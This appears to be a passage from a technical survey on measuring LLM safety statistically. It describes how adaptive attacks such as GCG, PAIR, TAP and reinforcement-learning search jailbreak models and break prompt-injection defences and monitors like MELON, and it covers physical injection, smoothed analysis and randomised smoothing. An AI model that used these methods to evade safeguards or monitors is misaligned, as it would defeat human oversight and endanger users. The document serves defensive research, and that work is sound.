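These estimates also depend on later queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries, as Jones and colleagues assume. They note that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model, a case they did not study. The ten highest scores in a sample of ordinary queries give no information about a query designed to score higher.

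### Failure rates with a stated distribution

Some researchers state the distribution that their estimate covers. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) test whether a model treats people differently when only the gender or race in a prompt changes. They define a distribution of prefixes, draw 50 of them, put each in front of the same prompts, and compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased response. They call the interval a certificate, although it bounds only the average over the distribution and gives no guarantee for any single prefix.

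The interval is a Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the limit for zero failures to any number of failures. Its upper end is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. For no failures in 50 tests, the interval is 0% to 7.1%.

The choice of prefixes can change the result greatly. With prefixes made of random tokens, the average interval for the probability of an unbiased response from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, was 92% to 100% on one set of prompts, about the highest possible with 50 samples. With prefixes that randomly mixed and altered known jailbreaks, it was 22% to 42% on the same prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 92% or above in both cases. Chaudhary and colleagues call their results average-case because neither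 distribution consists of prefixes known to be the worst possible.

Safety is harder to guarantee over a conversation because each turn is another chance to fail. If every turn is safe with probability at least 99%, regardless of what came before, the guarantee for 50 turns is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this bound by grouping similar conversation states and bounding the turns within a group separately from the moves between groups.

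*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) avoids the multiplication by sampling whole conversations. For each harmful goal, the researchers collect 100 related but milder questions and link those with similar meanings. One of their distributions picks questions at random and adds a jailbreak to about a fifth of them. Another follows the links, tending to move closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal. A conversation fails if GPT-4o judges that any turn reveals the goal. The table gives the median bounds on the failure rate for cybercrime goals, from 50 conversations per goal.

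| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Linked questions, guided by refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss failed much more often on the refusal-guided questions, while DeepSeek-R1 failed more often on the random ones. Nova Premier's median interval is the one that 50 conversations without a failure produce, so it is consistent with a failure rate of either zero or 5%. The interval is valid even though the refusal-guided attacker uses feedback, because Wang and colleagues fixed the rule for choosing the next question before the test. It doesn't cover an attacker who follows a different rule, since that produces a different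 distribution of conversations.

*BEAVER* (2025) removes the uncertainty that comes from sampling a model's answers by computing, for each prompt, proven bounds on the probability that the output breaks a stated rule. The prompts are still a sample, with 300 per task drawn from combinations of a request and an adversarial set of standing instructions. Even if all 300 were safe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of risky prompts would be 1%, and it would apply only to that collection of instructions.

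Some protection carries over if the attacker stays close to the tested distribution. Let ε be the model's failure rate on the tested distribution, and suppose that the attacker's distribution makes no prompt more than c times as likely as the tested one does. Then the probability that the model fails on any one attempt is at most c × ε. If ε is 0.3% and c is 10, this limit is 3%. Once c exceeds about 330, the limit is above 100% and gives no information.

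The random-token prefixes that Chaudhary and colleagues tested were drawn from a distribution that includes every jailbreak of the chosen length, each with a tiny probability. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ prefixes, so 50 draws will almost certainly miss any particular one. An attacker who finds a working prefix using the model's feedback can then send it every time, which makes c about 10⁹⁴.

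## How optimised attacks find failures that random testing misses

Suppose a lock opens on one string of 20 characters, each of which can be any of 100 symbols. A random guess has a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of opening it, so guessing is hopeless. But if the lock also displays how many characters of each guess are right, an attacker can find the characters one at a time, trying symbols in each position until the count shows which is right. This takes at most 100 tries per character, or 2,000 in total.

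Random testing cannot distinguish the two locks, because each opens on one string in 10⁴⁰. That rate determines how long a blind search takes, but the length of an informed search depends on what the attacker learns from a wrong guess.

The guesses can still be random. Suppose the attacker changes one randomly chosen character to a random symbol each time and keeps the change only if the count goes up. If every character is wrong at the start, this opens the lock after about 7,000 tries on average. Each change is a random perturbation, but the attack works because the attacker discards the changes that don't help. Less detailed feedback makes the search longer. If the display showed only how many of the string's four blocks of five characters were completely right, the attacker would need up to 4 × 10¹⁰ tries.

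### What an attacker learns from a refusal

An attacker can often measure progress before an attack succeeds, because a language model's output tends to change gradually before the model fails outright. The most direct measure is the probability that the model computes for each possible next token. A model may refuse almost every time and still have a one in 100,000 chance of starting its answer with agreement. If a change to the prompt raises that to one in 10,000, the attacker has made progress, although the visible answer is still a refusal.

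An attacker who sees only text can ask another language model to grade how close each answer came to the goal. If the target is an agent, a model that acts by calling tools such as an email program, the attacker can also measure how much of the intended action the agent got right. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) give an attack 0.4 points if the agent calls the right tool and divide the other 0.6 among the details of the call. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded cannot measure progress and is essentially back to random search.

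In one of OpenAI's tests, the target model has to keep a PIN secret. OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, learned to find the PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible PINs into groups and working out which group held the right one. If each answer halves the possibilities, 14 answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN.

Most prompts are harder to search than the lock. Each character of the lock's string counts separately, but tokens affect one another's meaning, so a search can reach a prompt that no single change improves. The score can also be misleading. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. This worked because language models tend to echo repeated text, so the high score was weak evidence about the defence under test.

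### GCG and PAIR

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an attack for models whose parameters the attacker can read. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) add a suffix to a harmful request and adjust the suffix's tokens to make the model more likely to begin its reply affirmatively. They found that a model that begins this way usually goes on to give the harmful answer. GCG uses the gradient to make a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement token would help, and shortlists the most promising ones for each position. It then tries a random batch of replacements from the shortlists, keeps the best one and repeats. The suffix usually ends up meaningless because the attack's objective doesn't reward readable text.

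A typical run of the attack tries about 256,000 of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token suffixes. On Vicuna, an open model from 2023, the attack elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Suffixes optimised on small open models also worked on commercial models of the time, succeeding up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attack that needs only text access and produces readable prompts. One model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacking model receives the answer and the verdict and rewrites the prompt. The researchers allowed up to 90 queries per request, split into 30 conversations of at most three rounds, which favoured variety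 over refinement. PAIR broke GPT-4 on 48% of requests, using about 24 queries per success, but Llama 2 on only 4% and Claude 2 on none. The judge had missed 47% of jailbreaks in a check against human labels, so the true rates may have been higher.

Both attacks do worse on newer models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts GCG and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an extension of PAIR that develops several rewrites at once and drops the weakest, to prompt injection. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded 24% of the time and TAP 45%. On GPT-5, TAP succeeded just under 5% of the time, although one version succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks over repeated runs. GCG needs the model's parameters, so the researchers could only test GPT-5 with suffixes optimised on open models, which worked less than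 1% of the time.

The same study tested the lesson of the lock example on a real model. Surrounding the injected instruction with random text did significantly worse than either attack. But a version of GCG that proposed tokens at random and kept the best-scoring ones succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with 25% for the version guided by gradients, so how the attack selected tokens mattered more than how it proposed them. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, had already combined this kind of random search with hand-written prompts to break several models from 2023 and 2024 on every request they tried.

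In Best-of-N jailbreaking, each attempt is independent, while in a sequential attack, the attacker can use the results of earlier attempts. OpenAI compared the two approaches by giving the same attacking model the same number of queries for each. The sequential attack succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues describe attacks of this kind as a loop in which the attacker proposes inputs, scores them, selects the best and updates the way it makes proposals. They used four families of search:

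- **Gradient methods** use the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens. The researchers used GCG, on one defence only, because they consider gradient methods unreliable for text.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains the attacking model itself. It gets five tries per session, sees the target's output and a score after each, and training then makes its higher-scoring behaviour more likely.
- **Model-guided search** keeps a pool of candidate attacks. A language model rewrites promising ones after reading how the target responded, and another model grades the results from 1 to 10. Each task allows up to 800 queries.
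- **People** write and revise attacks by hand, in this case in an online contest.

The twelve defences fall into four types. Three change the prompt: Spotlighting marks off trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds text optimised to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that flag suspicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel, for example, checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspect text.

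For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. They also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Data Sentinel. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and messaging tasks for agents, model-guided search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from the reported 2% to 96%.

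The table shows results for the other seven defences on 80 AgentDojo cases. The fixed attack is a template supplied with the benchmark. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence in place.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
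| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Every defence, including one that did nothing, would therefore have scored perfectly in a static test on that model.

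The adaptive attack was weakest against PIGuard and GPT-5 Mini, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini. They did not test this, and their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so they would probably have to use the extra budget to start new searches.

The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model did not have the details of MELON. Once it had them, it wrote injections that took effect only during the user's real task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

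None of the twelve defences uses smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote. MELON's paper calls the defence provable, but Nasr and colleagues observe that it implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing the replacement request. The study is therefore strong evidence against testing with fixed sets of attacks, but it doesn't test certificates. If a certificate's proof is correct and its assumptions hold, no attack within the certified radius can succeed, however well the attacker knows the defence. The researchers also left out defences that commit an agent to a plan before it reads untrusted text, because the study's attacks would necessarily fail on most of the chosen tasks.

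### The contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know whether a defence was in place. The automated search attempted 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence and succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on each of the 29. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each challenge and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

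Nasr and colleagues report that contestants beat every challenge, but their tables list a success rate of 0.0% per submission for a few, including GPT-5 both with and without the Protect AI filter. Successes there were either extremely rare or absent. Rates per submission are also a poor way to compare defences, because a submission may come from an expert or from someone sending the same text over and over. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting and only 29% without it.

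### Whether a costlier attack is good enough

Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, but only if the computation needed is beyond current technology. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard. A defender can object that real attackers have limited budgets, so a defence that makes attacks more expensive is worth having even if a well-funded laboratory can break it. Nasr and colleagues do think that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

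The defences appear to have added few queries to the attacks that worked. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard, the highest median for that model. These medians exclude tasks on which the search never succeeded, so they understate the increase.

An attacker may also be able to reuse an attack. Hofer and colleagues used TAP to optimise a single wrapper for many tasks and goals, which took about 2.4 hours per run, compared with 0.6 hours for a single task. On Qwen3-4B, the reusable wrapper worked as often as the attacks made for one task.

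The effort needed to find an attack matters more when the attacker gets no feedback from the real target, as when someone plants text in a web page and never sees what the agent does with it. But the attacker may be able to practise elsewhere. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After using the simulation to develop attacks, GPT-Red got the real machine to cut an item's price to $0.50, order a new product for sale at a loss, and cancel another customer's order.

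### Defences that have held up better

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller than in Nasr and colleagues' results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful attack of each kind against several defences on Qwen3-4B. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, *Learning to Inject* (2026) found the same pattern as Nasr and colleagues. The model stopped almost all template attacks, but some attacks from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning still succeeded.

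Some of the better results come from checks outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks aimed at extracting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked, but a filter in ordinary application code, which checked answers before the user saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Because the attacks were adaptive, not independent draws from a fixed distribution, the 3/n rule can't be used to limit the failure rate to 0.02%, and the result shows only how the filter did against that attacker. The task also suits a filter, since code can look for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise harmful advice.

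*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's tool calls from outside the model. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time and the standard one 4.2%. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the standard attack, so the lower figure suggests the adaptive attack was weak. The paper warns that its single hand-written attack on one weak model can't show that the defence is strong.

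OpenAI instead made the model more resistant by training GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. GPT-Red had learned by attacking a group of models that were learning to resist it, so its training attacks kept changing. In a later exercise with scenarios withheld from training, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. However, GPT-5.6 had been trained on attacks from this same attacker, and a different one might find different weaknesses. On types of attack and scenario withheld from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. OpenAI says that robustness "remains far from solved".

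By November 2026, fixed attacks had largely stopped working on leading models, and attacks from a public human contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. That month, Kurakin and colleagues tested a different attacker, a group of 16 agents that shared notes and their best attempts and could query the target up to 320 times. The agents tried to make the target carry out a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. The strongest model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of 100 scenarios after 150 queries and in 66% after all 320. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, resisted in 5% and 1% at the same points. The tests left out the extra defences that Google places around its models, and a model may obey a harmless instruction more readily than a dangerous one.

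The results for Gemini 4 Argon also suggest that the agents improved during the attack. If each scenario had its own fixed failure rate and queries were independent, the share broken after 320 queries could be at most 320/150 times the share broken after 150, or about 28%. The actual figure was 34%, although with only 100 scenarios the difference could be due to chance.

The choice of attacking model made a larger difference. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon broke 13% of the scenarios within 150 queries when they attacked a copy of the same model. Agents running on any of three weaker Gemini models broke none with the same method and number of queries.

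## Smoothed analysis and who controls the noise

An attacker who finds a working prompt by search can usually submit exactly that prompt. Smoothed analysis assumes a weaker adversary, who can choose any input but must then let random noise alter it slightly. Spielman and Teng introduced the method in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2001) to explain why some algorithms that are extremely slow in the worst case are almost never that slow in practice.

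### Why the simplex method is fast

Their main example was the simplex method, which solves linear programs. A linear program is the problem of finding the largest value of a linear function under linear constraints, such as a factory's highest profit given limits on labour and materials. The constraints define a region with flat sides, and if there is a best value, it occurs at a corner. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, improving the value as it goes.

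In practice, the number of steps the simplex method takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a problem whose feasible region is a distorted cube. With d variables the cube has 2^d corners, and a standard version of the method visits every corner. For 50 variables, that is about 10¹⁵ corners.

In the 1970s and 1980s, several researchers proved that the simplex method is fast on average over random problems. Spielman and Teng doubted that this explained much, because real problems have structure that random ones lack. They quote the mathematician Alan Edelman, who thought it a mistake to "psychologically link a random matrix with the intuitive notion" of a typical matrix.

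They therefore let an adversary choose the problem and then add noise to it. If T(x) is the number of steps the algorithm takes on problem x, and g is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then

smoothed running time = maxₓ E_g T(x + σ‖x‖g).

The maximum is over all problems of a given size, and ‖x‖ is the magnitude of the numbers in the problem, so σ measures the noise relative to the input. This is the smoothed guarantee's formula with running time in place of failure probability. As σ shrinks to zero, it becomes the worst-case running time. When σ is so large that the noise swamps the original problem, it becomes the average running time over random problems.

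Spielman and Teng proved that, for a particular version of the simplex method, the smoothed running time is at most a polynomial in the number of variables d, the number of constraints n, and 1/σ. Their polynomial was enormous. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, give it as σ^(−30) d^55 n^86, leaving out logarithmic factors. For small σ, their own version of the method needs only about

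σ^(−1/2) × d^(11/4) × (log n)^(7/4)

steps, up to a constant. Halving the noise multiplies the first bound by about a billion and the second by only 1.4. They also prove that no version of the simplex method can have a much weaker dependence on the noise.

The proof starts from a two-dimensional shadow of the region. This shadow is a polygon, and the algorithm follows its outline, so the number of steps depends on the number of corners. Going once round a polygon turns you through 360 degrees. If every corner turned you by at least one degree, there could be at most 360 corners, so a long walk needs many corners that are almost flat. An almost flat corner requires the constraints to line up precisely, which noise makes unlikely. A sample from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lands within a distance h of any fixed plane with probability at most h/σ, wherever the adversary centres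 the distribution.

This explains the method's speed better than an average over random problems does. For small σ, the problems that noise can reach from any one starting point make up an exponentially small fraction of all random problems. The average could therefore be excellent even if the method were slow on every problem resembling an airline timetable. The smoothed bound rules this out. Spielman and Teng write in a later survey, also titled *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, that an algorithm with a good smoothed bound does well on "almost all inputs in every small neighborhood".

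### Whether real inputs contain the noise

The survey justifies the noise on the grounds that many inputs are measurements, whose last digits are unreliable. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, accept the theorems but dispute this account of where the noise comes from. In most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, because each constraint involves only a few variables. Gaussian noise replaces all the zeros with small numbers, producing a kind of problem that rarely occurs in practice.

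Spielman and Teng suggested a variant in which the noise leaves zero entries unchanged. Bach and colleagues show that under this variant, the simplex method with one common rule for choosing the next corner still takes exponentially many steps on Klee and Minty's problem, even when the noise in the non-zero entries is of constant size.

The non-zero entries also don't behave like independent measurements. In one well-known test problem, randomly changing the untidy-looking coefficients of a single constraint by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average. The coefficients presumably depend on one another in ways that independent noise destroys. So a smoothed bound can be correct but not apply to a system whose inputs lack the noise the theorem assumes.

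### Failures in a millionth of a line

Suppose a model's inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and it fails only on an interval of width one millionth. A number drawn at random causes failure one time in a million, but an adversary with exact control can pick a number in the interval and cause failure every time.

Now let the adversary pick any number, and add noise drawn uniformly from −0.01 to +0.01. The noisy number is spread evenly over a range of width 0.02, and at most one millionth of that width causes failure. The smoothed failure rate is therefore at most

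0.000001 / 0.02 = 0.00005,

or 5 in 100,000, even if the adversary knows exactly where the interval is. With noise of plus or minus 0.001, it would be 5 in 10,000. If the noise were no wider than the interval itself, the adversary could aim at the middle and always succeed.

With the noise added, no number is more than 50 times as likely as it would be under a uniform draw, so the earlier limit of c × ε applies with c = 50. Here, though, the noise guarantees that limit whatever the adversary picks.

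However, the limit weakens quickly as dimensions are added. If an input is a list of ten numbers and each receives noise of plus or minus 0.01, c is 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷. The result then depends on the shape of the failure region:

- If the model fails only when the first number falls in an interval of width one millionth, the smoothed rate is still at most 5 in 100,000, because the other nine numbers don't matter.
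- If the failures fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 0.02, a random input hits it about once in 10¹⁷ draws. An adversary who starts at the centre of the cube hits it every time, because the noise never leaves the cube.

Noise therefore helps when the failing inputs form a region that is thin in at least one direction, as with the simplex method's nearly flat corners. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) describes a difficulty that noise does not remove. An adversary chooses a three-layer neural network, Gaussian noise perturbs its parameters, and an algorithm has to learn to imitate the network from examples. Under a well-studied cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do this for every network the adversary might choose. Other researchers had already found an efficient algorithm for two-layer networks in the same setting.

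### Three premises, tested on a prompt

The interval bound holds only if the noise is added after the adversary chooses, the adversary can't predict or undo the noise, and the noise doesn't concentrate its probability in a narrow range.

A typed prompt usually fails the first premise because it reaches the model exactly as the sender wrote it, with no measurement noise. This makes σ zero, so the smoothed guarantee is just the worst-case one. An attacker may use random changes while looking for a prompt, as in Best-of-N jailbreaking, but then keeps the version that works. Those changes don't count as noise in smoothed analysis because they come before the attacker's final choice.

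The model samples its output after the attacker chooses the prompt, but the sampling probabilities depend on that prompt. An attacker can search for a prompt that makes the harmful answer almost certain, so sampling is not guaranteed to spread probability across many outputs.

Suppose the adversary in the interval example can predict that the next draw of noise will be +0.004. The adversary is then certain to cause a failure by submitting a number 0.004 below the middle of the interval. A system that generates its noise from a guessable starting value is vulnerable to this attack.

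Reusing noise causes a similar problem. If the system always adds the same noise to the same number, an attacker who tries slightly different numbers near the middle of the interval will find one that works after about 20,000 tries on average. That number then works every time. With fresh noise, it would work again only 5 times in 100,000.

The third premise is harder to satisfy for text than for numbers. The closest analogue to a prompt is a discrete version of smoothed analysis, in which an adversary writes a string of bits and each bit then flips with some probability. If noise replaces each character independently with probability 10%, a 200-character passage stays unchanged less than once in a billion times, but a 20-character passage stays unchanged 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If those 20 characters are enough to make the model fail, the smoothed failure rate is at least 12%.

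Even when noise spreads probability thinly over many texts, those texts may all mean the same thing. A model can often still understand an instruction with several wrong letters. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested defences that act on the prompt, including one that makes random character changes, against attacks that work through their meaning. According to the paper, the character changes failed because they left the attack itself intact. In 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence.

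### Microphones, cameras and paraphrasers

Some attackers have to send their instructions through a noisy channel, such as a camera photographing a printed page from an angle or a microphone picking up speech in a loud room. These attackers can't choose the exact pixels or sound values that reach the model, so the first premise holds.

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed printed instructions where a camera on a small robotic vehicle would see them. The attack required no access to the model and no knowledge of what the user would ask. The researchers chose the wording in advance, partly for how reliably models could read it, and placed the text where it was likely to attract the model's attention. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time even when the researchers varied the text's distance, lighting and rotation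 and added motion blur.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, tested the same idea on 12 models using photographs from smart glasses in more than 200 real places. The highest attack success rate was 96% in simulation and 60% in real settings. This is consistent with a noisy camera weakening the attack without stopping it, although the two maxima may come from different models or tasks.

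In both papers, the attacker looks for the text with the highest average success over the questions a user might ask. This is a maximum over an average, as in the smoothed guarantee. The attacker wants text that works under most conditions, such as a short, clearly printed instruction, and there is no reason to expect such text to be fragile. These experiments give lower bounds on the smoothed failure rate, and the bounds are high.

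The evidence on sound is thinner. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes optimised recordings that seem harmless but make a model give a harmful answer. In one test, the researchers added noise to recordings for 23 requests and played them to three models. When they raised the noise from a hundredth of the recording's power to a tenth, the number of successful attacks fell from 12 to 6 on one model and from 17 to 15 on another. On the third it rose from 7 to 8, which could easily be chance. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that spoken jailbreaks still worked when played through the air, though less often than when fed in directly. It does not give full trial counts.

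In a 2023 defence by Neel Jain and colleagues, the noise comes from a second language model, which paraphrases the prompt before the main model reads it. This changes the exact sequence of tokens, so it should disrupt a meaningless suffix like the ones GCG produces. But the paraphraser is supposed to preserve the prompt's meaning, even when the prompt is a harmful request in plain language. The attacker also has some influence over the distribution of rewrites, because it depends on the prompt.

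*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) tested its attack against a paraphraser that stores its rewrite of each prompt and reuses it. This saves computation, but a prompt whose rewrite favours the attacker then gets the same rewrite every time.

### Attackers who learn from earlier noise

Real attackers send many prompts and learn from the results. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) allows for this. In each round, the adversary chooses a probability distribution after seeing all the earlier draws and the algorithm's responses. The only restriction is that the distribution must be smooth, meaning that it gives no set of inputs more than 1/s times its probability under a uniform draw. In the interval example, s is 0.02, so the limit is 50 times the uniform probability.

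Adapting to earlier draws helps the adversary little when the failure region is a single fixed interval. Each draw hits the interval with probability at most 5 in 100,000, whatever happened before, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 draws hits it is at most 5%. Other problems are harder because the algorithm's state depends on earlier draws, and the adversary can choose the next distribution to exploit that state.

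Haghtalab and colleagues handle these problems by hiding the adversary's draws among uniform ones. If the adversary wants a uniformly random point from a region that covers a share s of all inputs, the method draws k points uniformly from the whole space and picks one at random from those that land in the region. This point has the distribution the adversary wanted. The method fails only when all k points miss the region, which has probability (1 − s)^k. Any smooth distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions over regions at least this large, so the method works for all smooth distributions.

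With s = 0.02 and k = 1,000, the chance that any of 1,000 rounds fails is about 2 in a million. If no round fails, all 1,000 of the adversary's draws are among a million independent uniform draws. If an algorithm goes wrong only when too many inputs fall in the same small region, extra inputs can't prevent an error, so a proof that it works on the million uniform draws also covers the adversary's 1,000.

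One application is learning a rule from examples that arrive one at a time. An adversary who chooses each example exactly can keep the learner making mistakes, even when the rule is a single cut-off on a line. Against a smooth adversary, the learner's excess mistakes grow only as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the adversary adapts.

Smoothness isn't always enough. In another problem, lists of n numbers arrive one at a time, and an algorithm must add each list to a running total or subtract it, while keeping every entry of the total small. An adaptive adversary can choose lists nearly perpendicular to the current total, so that adding and subtracting both make it longer. After T rounds the largest entry is then of order √(T/n), as in the worst case, even though the distributions are smooth. Haghtalab and colleagues prove a much smaller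 upper bound on the entries, but only for smooth distributions that also favour no direction.

The theorem thus holds even against an attacker who remembers every earlier response, though its bounds are weaker by some logarithmic factors and some problems require extra conditions. It still requires a fresh random draw after each of the attacker's choices, and the limit on how concentrated the distribution can be must hold in every round.

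### Noise that piles up near the input

The noise may also be less evenly spread than a uniform or normal distribution. Cucker, Hauser and Lotz (2009), in *Adversarial Smoothed Analysis*, study noise concentrated around the input the adversary chose. Its density at distance r from that input is roughly proportional to r^(−β), so it becomes infinite at the input itself. The exponent β must be less than the number of dimensions, n.

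Their theorem concerns the condition number, which measures how strongly a small change in a problem affects its solution. A high condition number makes many numerical algorithms slow or inaccurate. The bound on the average logarithm of this number stays finite for every β below n, but one of its terms is multiplied by

1 / (1 − β/n),

which grows without limit as β approaches n.

The interval example, which has one dimension (n = 1), shows how much this can raise the failure rate. If the noise still stays within 0.01 of the chosen number, an adversary who aims at the middle of the interval gets a failure rate of 0.00005^(1−β). For β = 0, which is uniform noise, the rate is 5 in 100,000, as before. For β = 0.5 it is 0.7%, and for β = 0.9 it is 37%. The range of the noise is the same in all three cases, so we can tell little about safety from knowing that inputs vary by up to 0.01 unless we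 also know the distribution.

The theorem allows the density to be infinite at the chosen point, but it doesn't allow a positive probability of landing exactly on that point. It therefore doesn't cover character noise that leaves a short passage unchanged 12% of the time.

### Noise added by the defender

Attackers who can send exact text have no reason to add noise, and the noise a camera or microphone adds depends on its surroundings. The defender can do better by adding noise to the prompt after the attacker has sent it. The defender can then draw new noise each time, keep it secret, and choose how widely it spreads. This meets the premises about timing and prediction, but the failure rate will be low only if few of the altered prompts make the model fail. Randomised smoothing adds noise this way and takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, which makes it possible to certify the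 answer for that input.

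## Randomised smoothing and what its certificate proves

Randomised smoothing turns any image classifier into a new one whose answers provably survive small changes to the image. The original classifier is the base model and the new one is the smoothed model. To classify an image, the smoothed model works in three steps:

1. It makes many copies of the image and adds independent normal noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in each copy.
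2. The base model classifies each noisy copy.
3. The class with the most votes is the answer.

In smoothed analysis, a noisy input that makes the system fail counts as a failure. In randomised smoothing, it only adds one wrong vote, and the answer changes only if the wrong votes outnumber the correct ones. If the system's failure rate under noise stays below one half, taking enough votes reduces the failure rate of the final answer to practically zero.

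### How far the image can move

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move an image without changing the majority. Let p_A be the probability that the base model gives a noisy copy the most common class, A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed model then answers A for every image closer to the original than

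R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This distance is the certified radius. Defenders usually replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and 99% of noisy copies classified as A, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. Pixel values run from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), so a change of length 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, more than 160 times the certified radius.

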